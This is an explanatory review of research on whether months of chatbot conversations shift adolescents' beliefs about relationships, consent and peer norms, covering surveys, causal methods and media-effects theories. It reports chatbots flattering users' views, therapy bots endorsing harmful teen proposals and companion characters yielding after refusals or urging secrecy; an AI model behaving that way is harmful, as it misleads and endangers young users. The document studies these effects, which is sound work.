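# Measuring whether everyday chatbot use slowly changes adolescents' social norms

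## Social norms, adolescence and the question being asked

A social norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow partly because they think others follow it and expect them to do the same. Young people learn norms about friendship, romance and sex from their families, classmates, schools and the media, whose influence researchers have studied for decades. AI chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, are a recent addition. Adolescents use both general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which act as a friend, partner or character. They sometimes talk to these chatbots about their relationships, and researchers have begun to ask whether months or years of such conversations change what young people consider normal or acceptable. Nobody has a firm answer yet, and most of the relevant experiments tested adults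 over days or weeks.

In October, a 14-year-old in her first relationship might ask a chatbot whether it is fine to look through her boyfriend's phone. In January she might ask whether a friend overreacted when someone looked through hers, and in spring whether it is all right to keep asking a person who has already said no. In between, she uses the chatbot for French homework, a birthday message and a lot of idle chat. None of the replies seems memorable to her. The question is whether, by June, she thinks differently about looking through a partner's phone or accepting a refusal than she would have without the chatbot.

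### What could change

"Think differently" covers several beliefs, and one can change without the others. A descriptive norm is a belief about what others do, such as "most couples in my year go through each other's phones". An injunctive norm is a belief about what others approve or disapprove of, such as "my friends would find it creepy". Her personal attitude is what she herself thinks is right. Consent beliefs concern when sexual agreement is needed, how people give it, and whether anyone may assume it or withdraw it. They can take any of these forms. For the same situation, "most people ask again" is a descriptive norm, "my friends expect you to stop" is an injunctive norm, and "you should stop" is a personal attitude.

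Descriptive and injunctive norms can differ very little in wording. *The G-NORM Scale*, which presents a questionnaire on gender norms, gives the example of child marriage. A person may believe that most girls in the community marry before 18 without necessarily believing that most people there think girls *should*. *Behavioral contagion on social media* uses the example of organ donation. Many people regard donating as admirable but far fewer sign the register, so someone who knows both facts holds an injunctive norm in favor of donating and a descriptive norm of not signing up.

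Suppose the chatbot tells the 14-year-old that plenty of couples check each other's phones and that it tends to damage trust. She might then think the practice is more common than she had assumed and also dislike it more. If one researcher asked her only how common it is and another asked only whether it is acceptable, the first would accurately record a change for the worse and the second an improvement.

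People can also wrongly believe that their private views differ from those of everyone around them, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. *Modelling social norms* includes this possibility in its account of how norms work. For example, every girl in a class might dislike phone-checking but assume that the others accept it. A chatbot that corrected this mistake would change an injunctive norm without changing anyone's personal attitude.

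Social and personal norms may also change at different speeds. *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* argues that social norms change faster. Its researchers asked participants at five points in time about a case of playing the piano through headphones. They asked separately what others do, what others believe people should do, and what the participant was "deeply convinced" people should do. If beliefs about others generally change first, a study that measures only personal attitudes may miss an early change, and a study that measures only perceived norms may detect a change that never reaches personal attitudes.

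Beliefs about others matter because people act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people's views of what one ought to do match their behaviour only when they prefer to conform if others do, and expect that others will. So the girl could still think phone-checking is wrong but start doing it because she has come to believe that everyone does. *The G-NORM Scale* draws on another theory, in which the two kinds of perceived norm interact, so a belief that others do something has more influence when people also believe that others approve of it, and less when they believe that others disapprove.

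A question about norms also has to specify who the "others" are, such as friends, family or the community, because the same girl may expect tolerance from one group and outrage from another. When a chatbot refers to "most people" or "many couples", it is seldom clear who they are, and a 14-year-old may apply the phrase to her own school, about which the chatbot has no information.

A social norm belongs to a group, so a change in one girl's beliefs becomes a change in a norm only if enough of the people around her come to hold similar expectations and act on them. Those people can include classmates who never open a chatbot.

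### Why adolescence

Most people have their first romantic relationships in their teens, when they have little experience to check advice against and the opinion of peers carries unusual weight. *Behavioral contagion on social media* describes descriptive norms as a shortcut that people use above all in new situations, where they lack guidance on what is appropriate. A first relationship is a clear example of such a situation. The psychologist Eva Telzer, who studies young people's use of AI at the University of North Carolina, worries that they will stop trusting their own judgement. In a 2025 news story carried by MarketBeat, she described teenagers who need feedback from AI before they can tell whether an idea is "OK or not".

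Age may also affect how far adolescents believe a chatbot's reply. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that advises families on media, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Of the 13- and 14-year-olds, 27% trusted advice from an AI companion, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Half of all the teenagers did not trust such advice, but it could still influence them, since people absorb a lot from sources they say they distrust.

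All this is reason to expect adolescents to be more open to influence than adults, but it is not evidence that chatbots influence them. It also makes the research harder, because a 14-year-old's views on relationships will probably shift over a school year whether or not she uses a chatbot, so researchers can't infer the cause from the shift alone.

### How many adolescents use chatbots, and for what

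The best-documented figures for the United States come from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. The main uses were information (57%) and schoolwork (54%). Fewer had ever used a chatbot for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%), though 21% of Black teenagers had used one for support or advice. Only 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots.

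Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, criminologists who run a research centre on cyberbullying, surveyed 3,466 American teenagers of the same ages. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 60.2% of them had used a chatbot at least once or twice, a share similar to Pew's. But only 11.4% used one every day or nearly every day, well under half of Pew's figure. Personal uses, however, were far more common than in Pew's survey. Among those who had used a chatbot, 65.6% had gone to one for advice or guidance, 60.1% for friendship, and more than a third for romantic companionship.

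The most likely explanation is that teenagers in the two surveys had different things in mind. Hinduja and Patchin asked about "conversational AI chatbots", which *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) equates with AI companions. A teenager who took the phrase that way might not count daily homework sessions with ChatGPT, which Pew's question would include. Common Sense Media's survey shows how broadly "companion" can be understood. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% had ever used one, which is higher than Pew's share for chatbots of every kind. Yet 46% of respondents said they used AI companions as a tool or program, and just 8% for romantic or flirtatious interactions. If more than a third of Hinduja and Patchin's users sought romantic companionship, that is over 20% of all the teenagers they surveyed, more than twice Common Sense Media's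 8%, even though both national surveys covered the same age group and asked something close to the same question.

Another widely repeated figure covers students' friends as well as the students themselves. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 for *Hand in Hand*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties nonprofit. They asked whether the student "or a friend of theirs" had talked with AI for various purposes in the 2024–25 school year. Of these students, 43% said yes for relationship advice, 42% for having a friend or companion, and 19% for having a romantic relationship. Michigan Public used the last figure in its headline *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), which continued "or knows someone who has". That qualifier is essential because the question did not separate students' own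 relationships from their friends'.

For example, suppose 3.5% of students had had such a relationship, every student had five close friends and knew all about them, and friends were no more alike than strangers. The chance that at least one person in a group of six had had such a relationship would be 1 − 0.965⁶, or about 19%. Real friends resemble each other and keep secrets, so the true share may well be higher than 3.5%, but it can't be worked out from the survey.

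Young people's use of AI varies widely between countries. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported in November 2026 that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain. Many of these respondents were adults, so the figures do not apply directly to 14-year-olds. An earlier survey by the same lab covered only ages 13 to 17. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, found that 36% of their American respondents used chatbots daily, but the survey included only teenagers who had already used one. If 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, as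 Pew found, then about 23% of all American teenagers use them daily.

In all three countries that Bickham and colleagues studied (the United States, Brazil and France), more than half of the teenagers had also talked to parents or peers about the topics they took to a chatbot, so the chatbot was often one of several sources of advice. But RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of them had told nobody about it, so nobody else could contradict the advice they got.

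Studying norms requires a measure of exposure, meaning how much conversation a person has had with a chatbot and of what kind, and most of these figures don't provide one. "Ever used" puts a boy who once asked for the quadratic formula in the same group as the girl who spent a year asking about phones and consent. None of the figures above shows how many adolescents discuss relationships with a chatbot week after week, or what the chatbot tells them.

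### The causal question

Y(1) is the girl's score in June on some measure of her beliefs, after her year of conversations. Y(0) is the score she would have had that June without them. The effect of the conversations on her is Y(1) − Y(0). A researcher can observe Y(1), but nobody can observe Y(0), because the year without the conversations did not happen.

Any claim about the effect of chatbots includes a claim, often unstated, about what they replace. A girl who asks a chatbot a question might otherwise have asked an older sister, searched a forum full of resentful strangers, or asked no one. A mediocre chatbot could be better for her than the forum but worse than the sister.

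Since researchers can't measure effects on individuals, they look for average effects across groups. The obvious approach is to compare adolescents who use chatbots with those who don't. Suppose that on a 100-point scale of how acceptable phone-checking is, users average 40 and non-users 30. If those same users would have averaged 37 without ever using a chatbot, then chatbot use accounts for only three of the ten points, and the other seven would have existed anyway. A survey comparing the two groups would show the ten-point difference but not how much of it chatbot use caused.

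One source of the seven points is confounding, in which a third factor influences both chatbot use and beliefs, linking them without either causing the other. A girl with a jealous boyfriend has more reason both to ask a chatbot about phones and to see phone-checking as normal. The other main source is reverse causation, in which beliefs lead to chatbot use. A boy who already thinks "no" is open to negotiation may prefer a companion chatbot that rarely refuses him.

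Pew's survey contains an example, though it concerns cheating and not romance. McClain and colleagues asked teenagers how often students at their school use chatbots to cheat, which is a question about a descriptive norm. Overall, 59% said at least somewhat often. The figure was 76% among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, which implies roughly 40% among the rest. Three explanations fit these percentages equally well. Using chatbots may make cheating look common, teenagers who think everyone cheats may feel freer to start using chatbots, or cheating may be common in some schools, where students both see it and join in.

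The same caution applies to a pattern that Laird and colleagues stress. Among students who reported that their school used AI in many ways, 32% said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI, compared with 16% of those who reported that their school used it in some ways and 9% of those who reported few or none. Schools that adopt a lot of AI may differ from others in many ways, and students who notice AI everywhere in class may also notice it more among their friends. Gallup's researchers found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but said that the data could not show whether loneliness led to the use, the use affected their social lives, or other circumstances explained both.

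Randomisation deals with both problems. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, jealous boyfriends, strict parents and earlier beliefs will be spread roughly evenly across both groups, as will factors nobody thought to record. Any later difference between the groups is due to either the chatbot or chance. Researchers usually express the uncertainty from chance as a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Pew's margin of error, 3.3 percentage points either way, is the same idea applied to a survey. But researchers cannot easily keep a teenager away from chatbots for a whole school year, or stop her friends from sharing their own chatbots' answers with her.

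Studies measure beliefs on different scales, so researchers often convert a difference into the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely they spread around the average). If one group averages 2.16 on a five-point scale, the other averages 2.00 and the standard deviation is 0.8, then *d* is 0.16 / 0.8, or 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group would outscore about 58% of the lower group, compared with 50% if the groups had the same average. Small shifts in an average can still matter at the extremes. If 5% of the lower group hold views beyond a worrying threshold, a *d* of 0.2 would put about 7.4% of the higher group beyond it.

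Most research on persuasion studies the effect of a single message, which is much simpler than the girl's year of conversations. Participants read a text that argues for a position, and a few minutes later the researchers ask what they think. A chatbot's influence on her would be slow and diffuse. It would come from a great many conversations, hardly any of them meant to persuade, whose content depends on what she happens to ask and which mix with everything she hears from friends, parents and television. Researchers would have no single moment to measure before and after, and she could not say herself which conversation changed her mind.

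Researchers also can't calculate the long-run effect by multiplying the short-run one by the number of conversations. Suppose an adolescent has one relevant conversation a week for 40 weeks, and each moves her belief by 0.01 standard deviations. If every shift lasts, the total is 0.4, which would be a large change for a belief of this kind. If half of the accumulated change fades before the next conversation, the total never exceeds 0.02. An experiment that measured her immediately after the first conversation would find the same 0.01 in both cases, if it could detect an effect that small.

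## Theories of how repeated conversation could change a norm

Whether small shifts fade or add up depends partly on how a conversation changes a belief. Researchers have several ideas about this, mostly borrowed from work on television, sexual media and friendship. The ideas differ on which belief should change, in whom and in what direction, so researchers could in principle use data to tell them apart. When applied to adolescents and chatbots, they are still mostly hypotheses.

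### Cultivation: what comes up often seems common

In 1967 George Gerbner and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began to monitor American television. Their cultivation theory holds that people who watch many hours of television come to believe that the real world resembles the one on screen. In *Trends in network television drama*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) counted what happened on screen and found that 64% of major characters in prime-time drama committed or suffered violence, while official figures showed about one violent crime a year for every 300 Americans. They then asked viewers whether the chance of being involved in violence in any given week was closer to one in ten or one in a hundred. If the theory is right, people who watch more than four hours a day should choose "one in ten", the answer closer to what television shows, more often than people who watch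 less than two.

The theory did not explain how this happens when most viewers know that drama is fiction. O'Guinn and Shrum (1997), in *The Role of Television in the Construction of Consumer Reality*, proposed an answer based on memory. People usually judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. O'Guinn and Shrum compared students who watched soap operas very heavily with students who watched very few. The heavy viewers gave higher estimates of how common the trappings of wealth were, and they answered faster, which suggests that examples came to mind more easily. But the students had chosen their own viewing habits, so other differences between them could explain the result.

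If the 14-year-old with the jealous boyfriend asks about phones, the replies might mention couples who check each other's. She would then remember the examples but forget where they came from. When someone asks her in June how many couples in her year do this, the examples would come to mind at once and she would guess high. This could happen even if the replies condemned phone-checking, because they would still give her more examples. The same process could also do good, since replies full of people who ask first and take no for an answer might make that behaviour seem ordinary.

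Cultivation should therefore mainly affect descriptive norms, which are beliefs about how common a behavior is. Heavy users should give higher estimates, and give them faster, for subjects that came up in their conversations. If their estimates were just as high for subjects they had never discussed, something else about heavy users would be the more likely cause.

Gerbner's team could treat television as one body of stories because they thought most people watched it unselectively. Chatbot conversations can't be treated this way because the chatbot responds to what each user types, so a girl's existing worries partly determine what she reads. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), companion chatbots also learn more about the user's preferences with each interaction and respond accordingly. Two girls who use a chatbot for the same number of hours may therefore read opposite advice, which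 makes time spent a much poorer measure of exposure than it was for television.

Privacy matters too. When a whole class watches the same drama, each student knows that the others saw it, and this can change what they expect of one another. When a student talks to a chatbot alone, her classmates don't know what it told her, and no parent is there to scoff at it.

### Rehearsing a script

According to psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, people learn behaviour by watching what others do and what consequences follow. In sexual script theory, young people learn roughly how sexual encounters unfold, including who makes the first move, what hesitation means and what usually happens next. *Our Scripted Sexuality* (2014), which tests a questionnaire on these beliefs, describes complementary scripts for women and men and treats the media as an important source of them. A companion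 chatbot lets its user take part in such a script rather than only watch it, as on television.

Suppose a boy asks out a chatbot character. It declines, he keeps asking, and eventually it agrees and seems delighted. He has practised persisting after a refusal, and it has worked. After enough repetitions, he may expect the same from a classmate. A differently designed character would stay friendly but keep refusing, and the story would continue only once he accepted that. A girl could use the same software to practise turning someone down until she can do it without apologising.

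Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed excerpts from young people's real Character.AI conversations to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Twelve of the 21 participants accepted romantic role-play under certain conditions, such as age-appropriate content. They thought it could let young people preview difficult situations and teach consent and respect, which parents and schools often neglect. Six considered it unacceptable for anyone under 18. Participants also objected to particular excerpts, including one in which a character started physical contact without asking and another in which a character told the user to keep a secret. The study collected informed opinions about what rehearsal might do, but did not measure whether the conversations had changed what the young people believed.

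A good test would compare adolescents who play a part in a dialogue with others who only read it. If rehearsal adds to the effect of cultivation, the players should change more than the readers, particularly in what they expect to happen after a refusal. The skill might also fail to transfer, so that a user who has become fluent at refusing a chatbot still freezes in front of a person.

### The chatbot as an apparent peer

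*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) draws on research known as "Computers Are Social Actors", which holds that people tend to treat software much like a person when it is responsive, uses social language and seems empathetic. Many children seem to do so. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a condition requiring professional help.

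A chatbot could affect the norms the girl perceives by making claims about other people, for instance that most teenagers would find phone-checking controlling. She might also take its reaction as a guide to theirs, so that when it shows no surprise at what she describes, she concludes that her friends wouldn't be surprised either. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) raises the subtler possibility that conversations with an opinionated chatbot change what users notice in later encounters and the criteria by which they judge other people.

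A chatbot is limited as a peer because it has no contact with a teenager's classmates. But where pluralistic ignorance has led the whole class to misjudge what their peers think, a chatbot that cites a sound survey might be more accurate than they are. It can also explain to a teenager who would never ask an adult that silence is not agreement and that anyone can withdraw consent.

Researchers could separate the chatbot's influence as a peer from the effect of its information by giving some adolescents the same advice in a leaflet. If the leaflet changed perceived norms as much as the chatbot did, the information would explain the change. If the chatbot changed them more, especially among adolescents who regard it as a friend, the apparent relationship would probably matter.

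### Affirmation and convergence: opposite effects on the spread of beliefs

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not this is warranted. It occurs with teenagers' questions too. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers posing as troubled teenagers made highly problematic proposals to ten chatbots. The chatbots endorsed almost a third of the proposals.

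*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out how a chatbot's agreement would affect a perfectly rational user. The user starts with a probability p(h) for each hypothesis h about the world and tells the chatbot one of them, h\*. An unbiased source would return evidence d drawn from the world as it is, but a sycophantic chatbot returns evidence drawn from p(d | h\*), the distribution expected if h\* were true. Unaware of this, the user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h). Averaged over all the hypotheses users might voice and all the replies they might get, the revised belief equals the original p(h). Users as a group therefore learn nothing, while individual users become increasingly certain of the hypotheses they suggested.

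In a simplified example, a hundred students each think there is a 50% chance that most couples in their year check each other's phones. Half tell a chatbot they suspect this is true, and half say they doubt it. The chatbot gives each student evidence that would be three times as likely if her hunch were right as if it were wrong. The first group now puts the chance at 75% and the second at 25%. After another round of equally strong evidence, they are at 90% and 10%, but the average across all the students is still 50%.

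Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by asking 557 adults to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. Among those given further examples by an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given random examples that fitted it. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. These results support the reasoning, but a puzzle that typically took about five minutes cannot show how long such confidence lasts or whether people treat advice about relationships in the same way.

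*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a more extreme chatbot, which picks the evidence that will most strengthen the view the user has just expressed. Even an ideal reasoner can then become almost certain of something false. Both models fit beliefs about what others do or approve of better than they fit personal attitudes, because evidence can show how many couples check each other's phones, but not whether they should. Affirmation can also help, as when a girl suspects she is entitled to say no but worries that this is rude, and the chatbot makes her surer.

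Adolescents' views can also harden without a chatbot's affirmation. Similarly, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that people who develop delusions while using chatbots might have followed the same course whatever the chatbot replied. Evidence that affirmation hardens views would therefore need a comparison group. Users who begin on different sides of a question should move further apart than similar non-users do, and the gap should grow most among those whose chatbots agree most readily.

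Chatbot use could also make people's norms converge. When millions of people ask a few similar models about jealousy and receive similar advice, each person's views may move a little towards that advice, and so towards everyone else's. This may happen even if people use different brands of chatbot. In 4,088 conversations about policy questions, *DeliberationBench* (2026) found no overall significant differences between models in how they changed participants' beliefs.

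Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, add a feedback loop. In their model, an AI system learns from its users' beliefs and broadcasts a summary, which the users mistake for independent information although it partly reflects their own views. They update their beliefs, the system learns from them again, and everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. If the system gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ and each user gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂, a group of n users settles on a false belief whenever n × λ₁ × λ₂ exceeds 1. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking and other outside information counteract the loop.

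They also examined real messages to ChatGPT and found that the variety of concepts in them dropped abruptly after some new versions were released, although in some cases it increased over time. A narrower range of messages does not necessarily mean a narrower range of beliefs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a finding that prolonged use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%, but this too may not reflect a change in the writers' beliefs.

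Whether convergence is good depends on what people converge on. Accurate advice about consent could bring a boy who thinks persistence is charming closer to everyone else's view, but giving everyone the same bad advice would spread its mistake. Gerbner and colleagues described a similar convergence among heavy television viewers, which they called mainstreaming. In their surveys, white Americans who watched more television were more mistrustful of other people. Non-white Americans were more mistrustful as a group, but less so if they watched more. The two groups therefore differed less among heavy viewers.

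The table gives an invented example of a school year in which half the students initially rate the acceptability of phone-checking at 40 out of 100 and half rate it at 60. Affirmation moves each group's rating five points away from the middle, and convergence moves it five points towards the middle.

| | First half | Second half | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
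| After affirmation | 35 | 65 | 50 | 15 |
| After convergence | 45 | 55 | 50 | 5 |

A study that compared only averages would report no effect in either case, although every student had changed. Researchers also have to measure the spread, but even that would stay the same if the two processes were equally strong. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) makes a similar point about politics, where the outcome depends on which of two opposed forces is stronger. Its researchers expected polarisation to be stronger.

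Researchers could separate the two processes by comparing types of chatbot. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* associates personalised systems with fragmentation and systems trained on everyone's pooled preferences with uniformity. A companion chatbot that remembers and flatters its user should therefore tend to widen differences, and a general-purpose chatbot without memory should tend to narrow them. Researchers also have to account for regression to the mean. People with extreme scores usually score closer to the middle the second time because some of the first score was chance. If a study followed only students with extreme views, their views would appear to converge even if chatbots had no effect.

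### Displacement: less practice with people

The last theory is that teenagers may use AI in place of difficult conversations with friends, family and partners, which does not depend on what the chatbot writes. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her colleagues argued this in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* (2026). They call it "relational displacement", according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. They also describe "maladaptive relational learning", in which constant validation leads young people to expect the same from friends and partners.

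Neugnot-Cerioli explains that the missing practice might matter because adolescents revise their assumptions when a reaction differs from what they expected, as when a joke falls flat or a friend takes offence. If the girl discusses phone-checking only with a chatbot, she never sees how her best friend reacts to it, so her belief about what her friends approve of goes uncorrected, even if the chatbot's advice is excellent. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* describes a possible vicious circle in which teenagers come to expect acceptance without conflict, find real people disappointing and withdraw further. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list a related concern about society as a whole, that a growing share of the social influence on people could come from AI instead of other humans. They present it as a hypothesis for others to test.

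But a chatbot can only displace conversations that would otherwise have happened. Ha and her colleagues note that teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQ, or who have little access to counselling, may find information through a chatbot that they could not get elsewhere. A shy boy who practises an apology with a chatbot and then delivers it has had a human conversation he would otherwise have missed. Most of the teenagers Bickham and colleagues surveyed also discussed these subjects with parents or peers, which is some reason to doubt that chatbots are replacing those conversations entirely.

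To test displacement, researchers would need to count adolescents' difficult conversations with people as well as their conversations with chatbots. Difficult conversations with people should become less frequent as chatbot conversations increase, and adolescents should then become worse at guessing what their friends think, which researchers can check by asking the friends. Researchers would also need to establish which change came first, because lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots after their friendships have already weakened. If contact with people held steady and beliefs changed anyway, some other process would have to be responsible.

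### Why the same chatbot may affect adolescents differently

Decades of research on other media have mostly found small and inconsistent average effects. Valkenburg and Peter (2013), in *Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, suggested that these averages may hide real differences between people. Their model has three kinds of susceptibility: dispositional (such as temperament and existing beliefs), developmental (such as age) and social (such as the views of family and friends). *Sexual Interaction in Digital Contexts and Its Implications for Sexual Health*, which applies the model to sexual media, explains that these characteristics influence both which media people choose and how they react to them. The effects can then change those characteristics, which in turn changes what the person chooses next.

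The same chatbot may affect adolescents differently depending on their families, friends and interests. A boy with strict parents, sensible friends and no interest in dating may use a companion chatbot for a year without any change in his beliefs. If a boy's friends already treat refusals as a challenge, he may seek out characters that give in, respond more strongly to them and have the same idea reinforced at school. Gerbner and colleagues used the term "resonance" for a similar pattern in people living in high-crime areas, who seemed especially susceptible to television's picture of a dangerous world.

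The match between content and existing beliefs may matter more for chatbots than for other media. *Sexually Explicit Internet Material and Adolescents' Sexual Uncertainty* describes the model's prediction that content which fits a person's dispositions reinforces them, and adds that content which clashes with them may challenge them. A sycophantic chatbot adapts to users' views without their having to search for content that suits them, as television viewers do, so susceptible adolescents may meet less content that could challenge them.

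An average effect can hide sizable changes in some adolescents' beliefs. If chatbot use shifted the beliefs of one adolescent in ten by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the others, the average effect would be *d* = 0.05, too small for most studies to detect. If a fifth of adolescents moved half a standard deviation in one direction, another fifth moved equally far in the other, and the rest did not change, the average effect would be zero.

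An adolescent's susceptibility may also change over time. *Changing or stable?* estimated that stable factors explain about half of the variation in how social media affected adolescents' well-being and self-esteem, and that changing circumstances or measurement error explain the rest. If something similar holds for chatbots and norms, a chatbot might barely affect the girl in October, when a close friend tells her that the boyfriend is behaving badly, but affect her much more in February, after she and the friend have fallen out.

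## How norms and beliefs about consent are measured in adolescents

Each of these theories predicts a change in a particular belief, so testing them requires separate measures of descriptive norms, injunctive norms and personal attitudes. Most questionnaires for teenagers cover only personal attitudes, and researchers sometimes report the results as norms. *Bystander Program Effectiveness to Reduce Violence Acceptance*, a high-school trial, asked students how far they personally agreed with statements about violence, averaged the answers by school and treated the averages as social norms. Those averages measure students' own reported views, not their beliefs about one another. *Psychometric validation of a novel community norms measure among youth*, which uses a 2022 survey in Eswatini, describes such proxies as the usual practice worldwide.

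### Scales for attitudes, consent and rape myths

Researchers usually measure these norms and beliefs with a scale, a set of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and then add up or average the ratings. *A Scale for the Assessment of Sexual Standards Among Youth* (Emmerink, van den Eijnden and colleagues, 2017) presents an attitude scale on the sexual double standard, the expectation that boys be sexually assertive and girls reserved. One statement they tested was "Girls like boys who take the lead in sex". A boy might agree because he approves of this or because he thinks it is how girls are. Emmerink and colleagues dropped that statement for statistical reasons, but they still consider it debatable whether their scale measures people's own double standard or society's.

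The best-known consent scale is the Sexual Consent Scale-Revised, which has 39 statements, including one that it is enough to ask for consent "at the beginning of a sexual encounter". *Validation of the Dutch Sexual Consent Scale-Revised* (Van Stam, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation on 555 people aged 16 to 25. One of the scale's five parts is called "Sexual Consent Norms", but most of its statements express personal attitudes, for example that consent is more necessary in a new relationship than in a committed one. The statement closest to an injunctive norm is that most people the respondent cares about think she should ask for consent, but it counts towards the attitude score instead.

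The Dutch survey also shows how much answers depend on phrasing. Respondents gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 7 to the statement that consent is equally important in all relationships, whether or not the partners have had sex before. They also gave an average of 5.3 to the statement that consent is more necessary in a new relationship, so many of them evidently agreed with both.

Knob, Chok and colleagues (2026), in *Youth characteristics in relation to their perceptions of sexual consent*, found something similar among 988 people aged 14 to 19 in Switzerland. 87% agreed that a partner must clearly say yes, and 60% agreed that a person who does not want sex must say so clearly, so at least 47% must have agreed with both. Knob and colleagues counted agreement with the second statement as inconsistent with affirmative consent, the principle that only a clear yes counts. But a girl might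 have agreed with it as advice on protecting herself. Even if she gave the approved answer to every other statement, they would have put her in their "hybrid" group, which contained 55.5% of the sample. The statement about saying no has much the same problem as another, that it is not always easy to know whether someone wants sex. They had already dropped that one because agreement could show either caution or tolerance of ambiguity.

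Rape-myth inventories cover false beliefs that excuse sexual violence or blame its victims. The Illinois Rape Myth Acceptance Scale, one of the measures in *A Peer Support Specialist–Delivered Sexual and Intimate Partner Violence Prevention Program*, includes the statement that a woman raped while drunk "is responsible for what happened". Few people now admit to agreeing with such blunt statements, and newer inventories use subtler ones. *Predictors for Acceptance of Sexual Aggression Myths Among People Using Cyberporn* (Ben Brahim, Vera Cruz and colleagues, 2025) used an inventory that includes "Many women tend to exaggerate the problem of male violence", though its participants were adults with an average age of 33. Sexism questions for schools are simpler, such as "Boys are better leaders than girls" in *Evaluating a sexual violence primary prevention program in Australian secondary schools*.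 These inventories measure adolescents' general views of women and victims rather than what they think their peers do, so a boy could reject every myth and still believe that all his friends keep asking after a refusal.

### What teenagers think others do and approve of

In *How Teens Navigate Sex, Relationships, and Social Media*, Ho, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,124 Americans aged 16 to 18 about both kinds of norm. For descriptive norms, the teenagers estimated what percentage of people their age, and of their close friends, had done certain things. In the table, "most" means an estimate of 60% or more.

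| Share of teenagers who believed that... | People their age | Close friends |
|---|---|---|
| most have had sex | 39% | 19% |
| most have had casual sex | 25% | 11% |
| most did not use a condom the last time they had sex | 24% | 14% |
| they disapprove of having several sexual partners at once | 42% | 61% |

The 25% who thought that most people their age had had casual sex were almost certainly wrong about the age group as a whole. Only 31% of respondents said they had ever been sexually active, and another 8% declined to answer. Even if everyone who declined had had sex, at most 39% could have had casual sex. Some of the 25% may still have been right about their own school, and 18-year-olds are more likely to have had sex than 16-year-olds. Girls were more likely than boys to think most people their age had had sex, although both were largely describing the same people.

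The last row of the table suggests pluralistic ignorance. Most respondents said their close friends disapproved of having several partners at once, but fewer than half said the same of people their age, even though people their age are mostly other teenagers' close friends. Suppose a school year has 100 students in 20 groups of five friends, and all 100 disapprove. Each student knows what four friends think but has to guess about the other 95 from gossip, television and the most outspoken students. If they all guess that the other 95 are relaxed about it, they are all wrong, and students who keep quiet to avoid seeming prudish give the others no evidence of the mistake.

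The survey can't prove that teenagers misjudge their peers, because Ho and colleagues' results on casual sex and multiple partners cover only what teenagers believe about others, not what those peers privately think. Teenagers may also describe their friends too favourably. In a study of chatbots, a girl who lowers her estimate of how common a view or behaviour is may simply have become better informed, and researchers can find out only if they also question her classmates.

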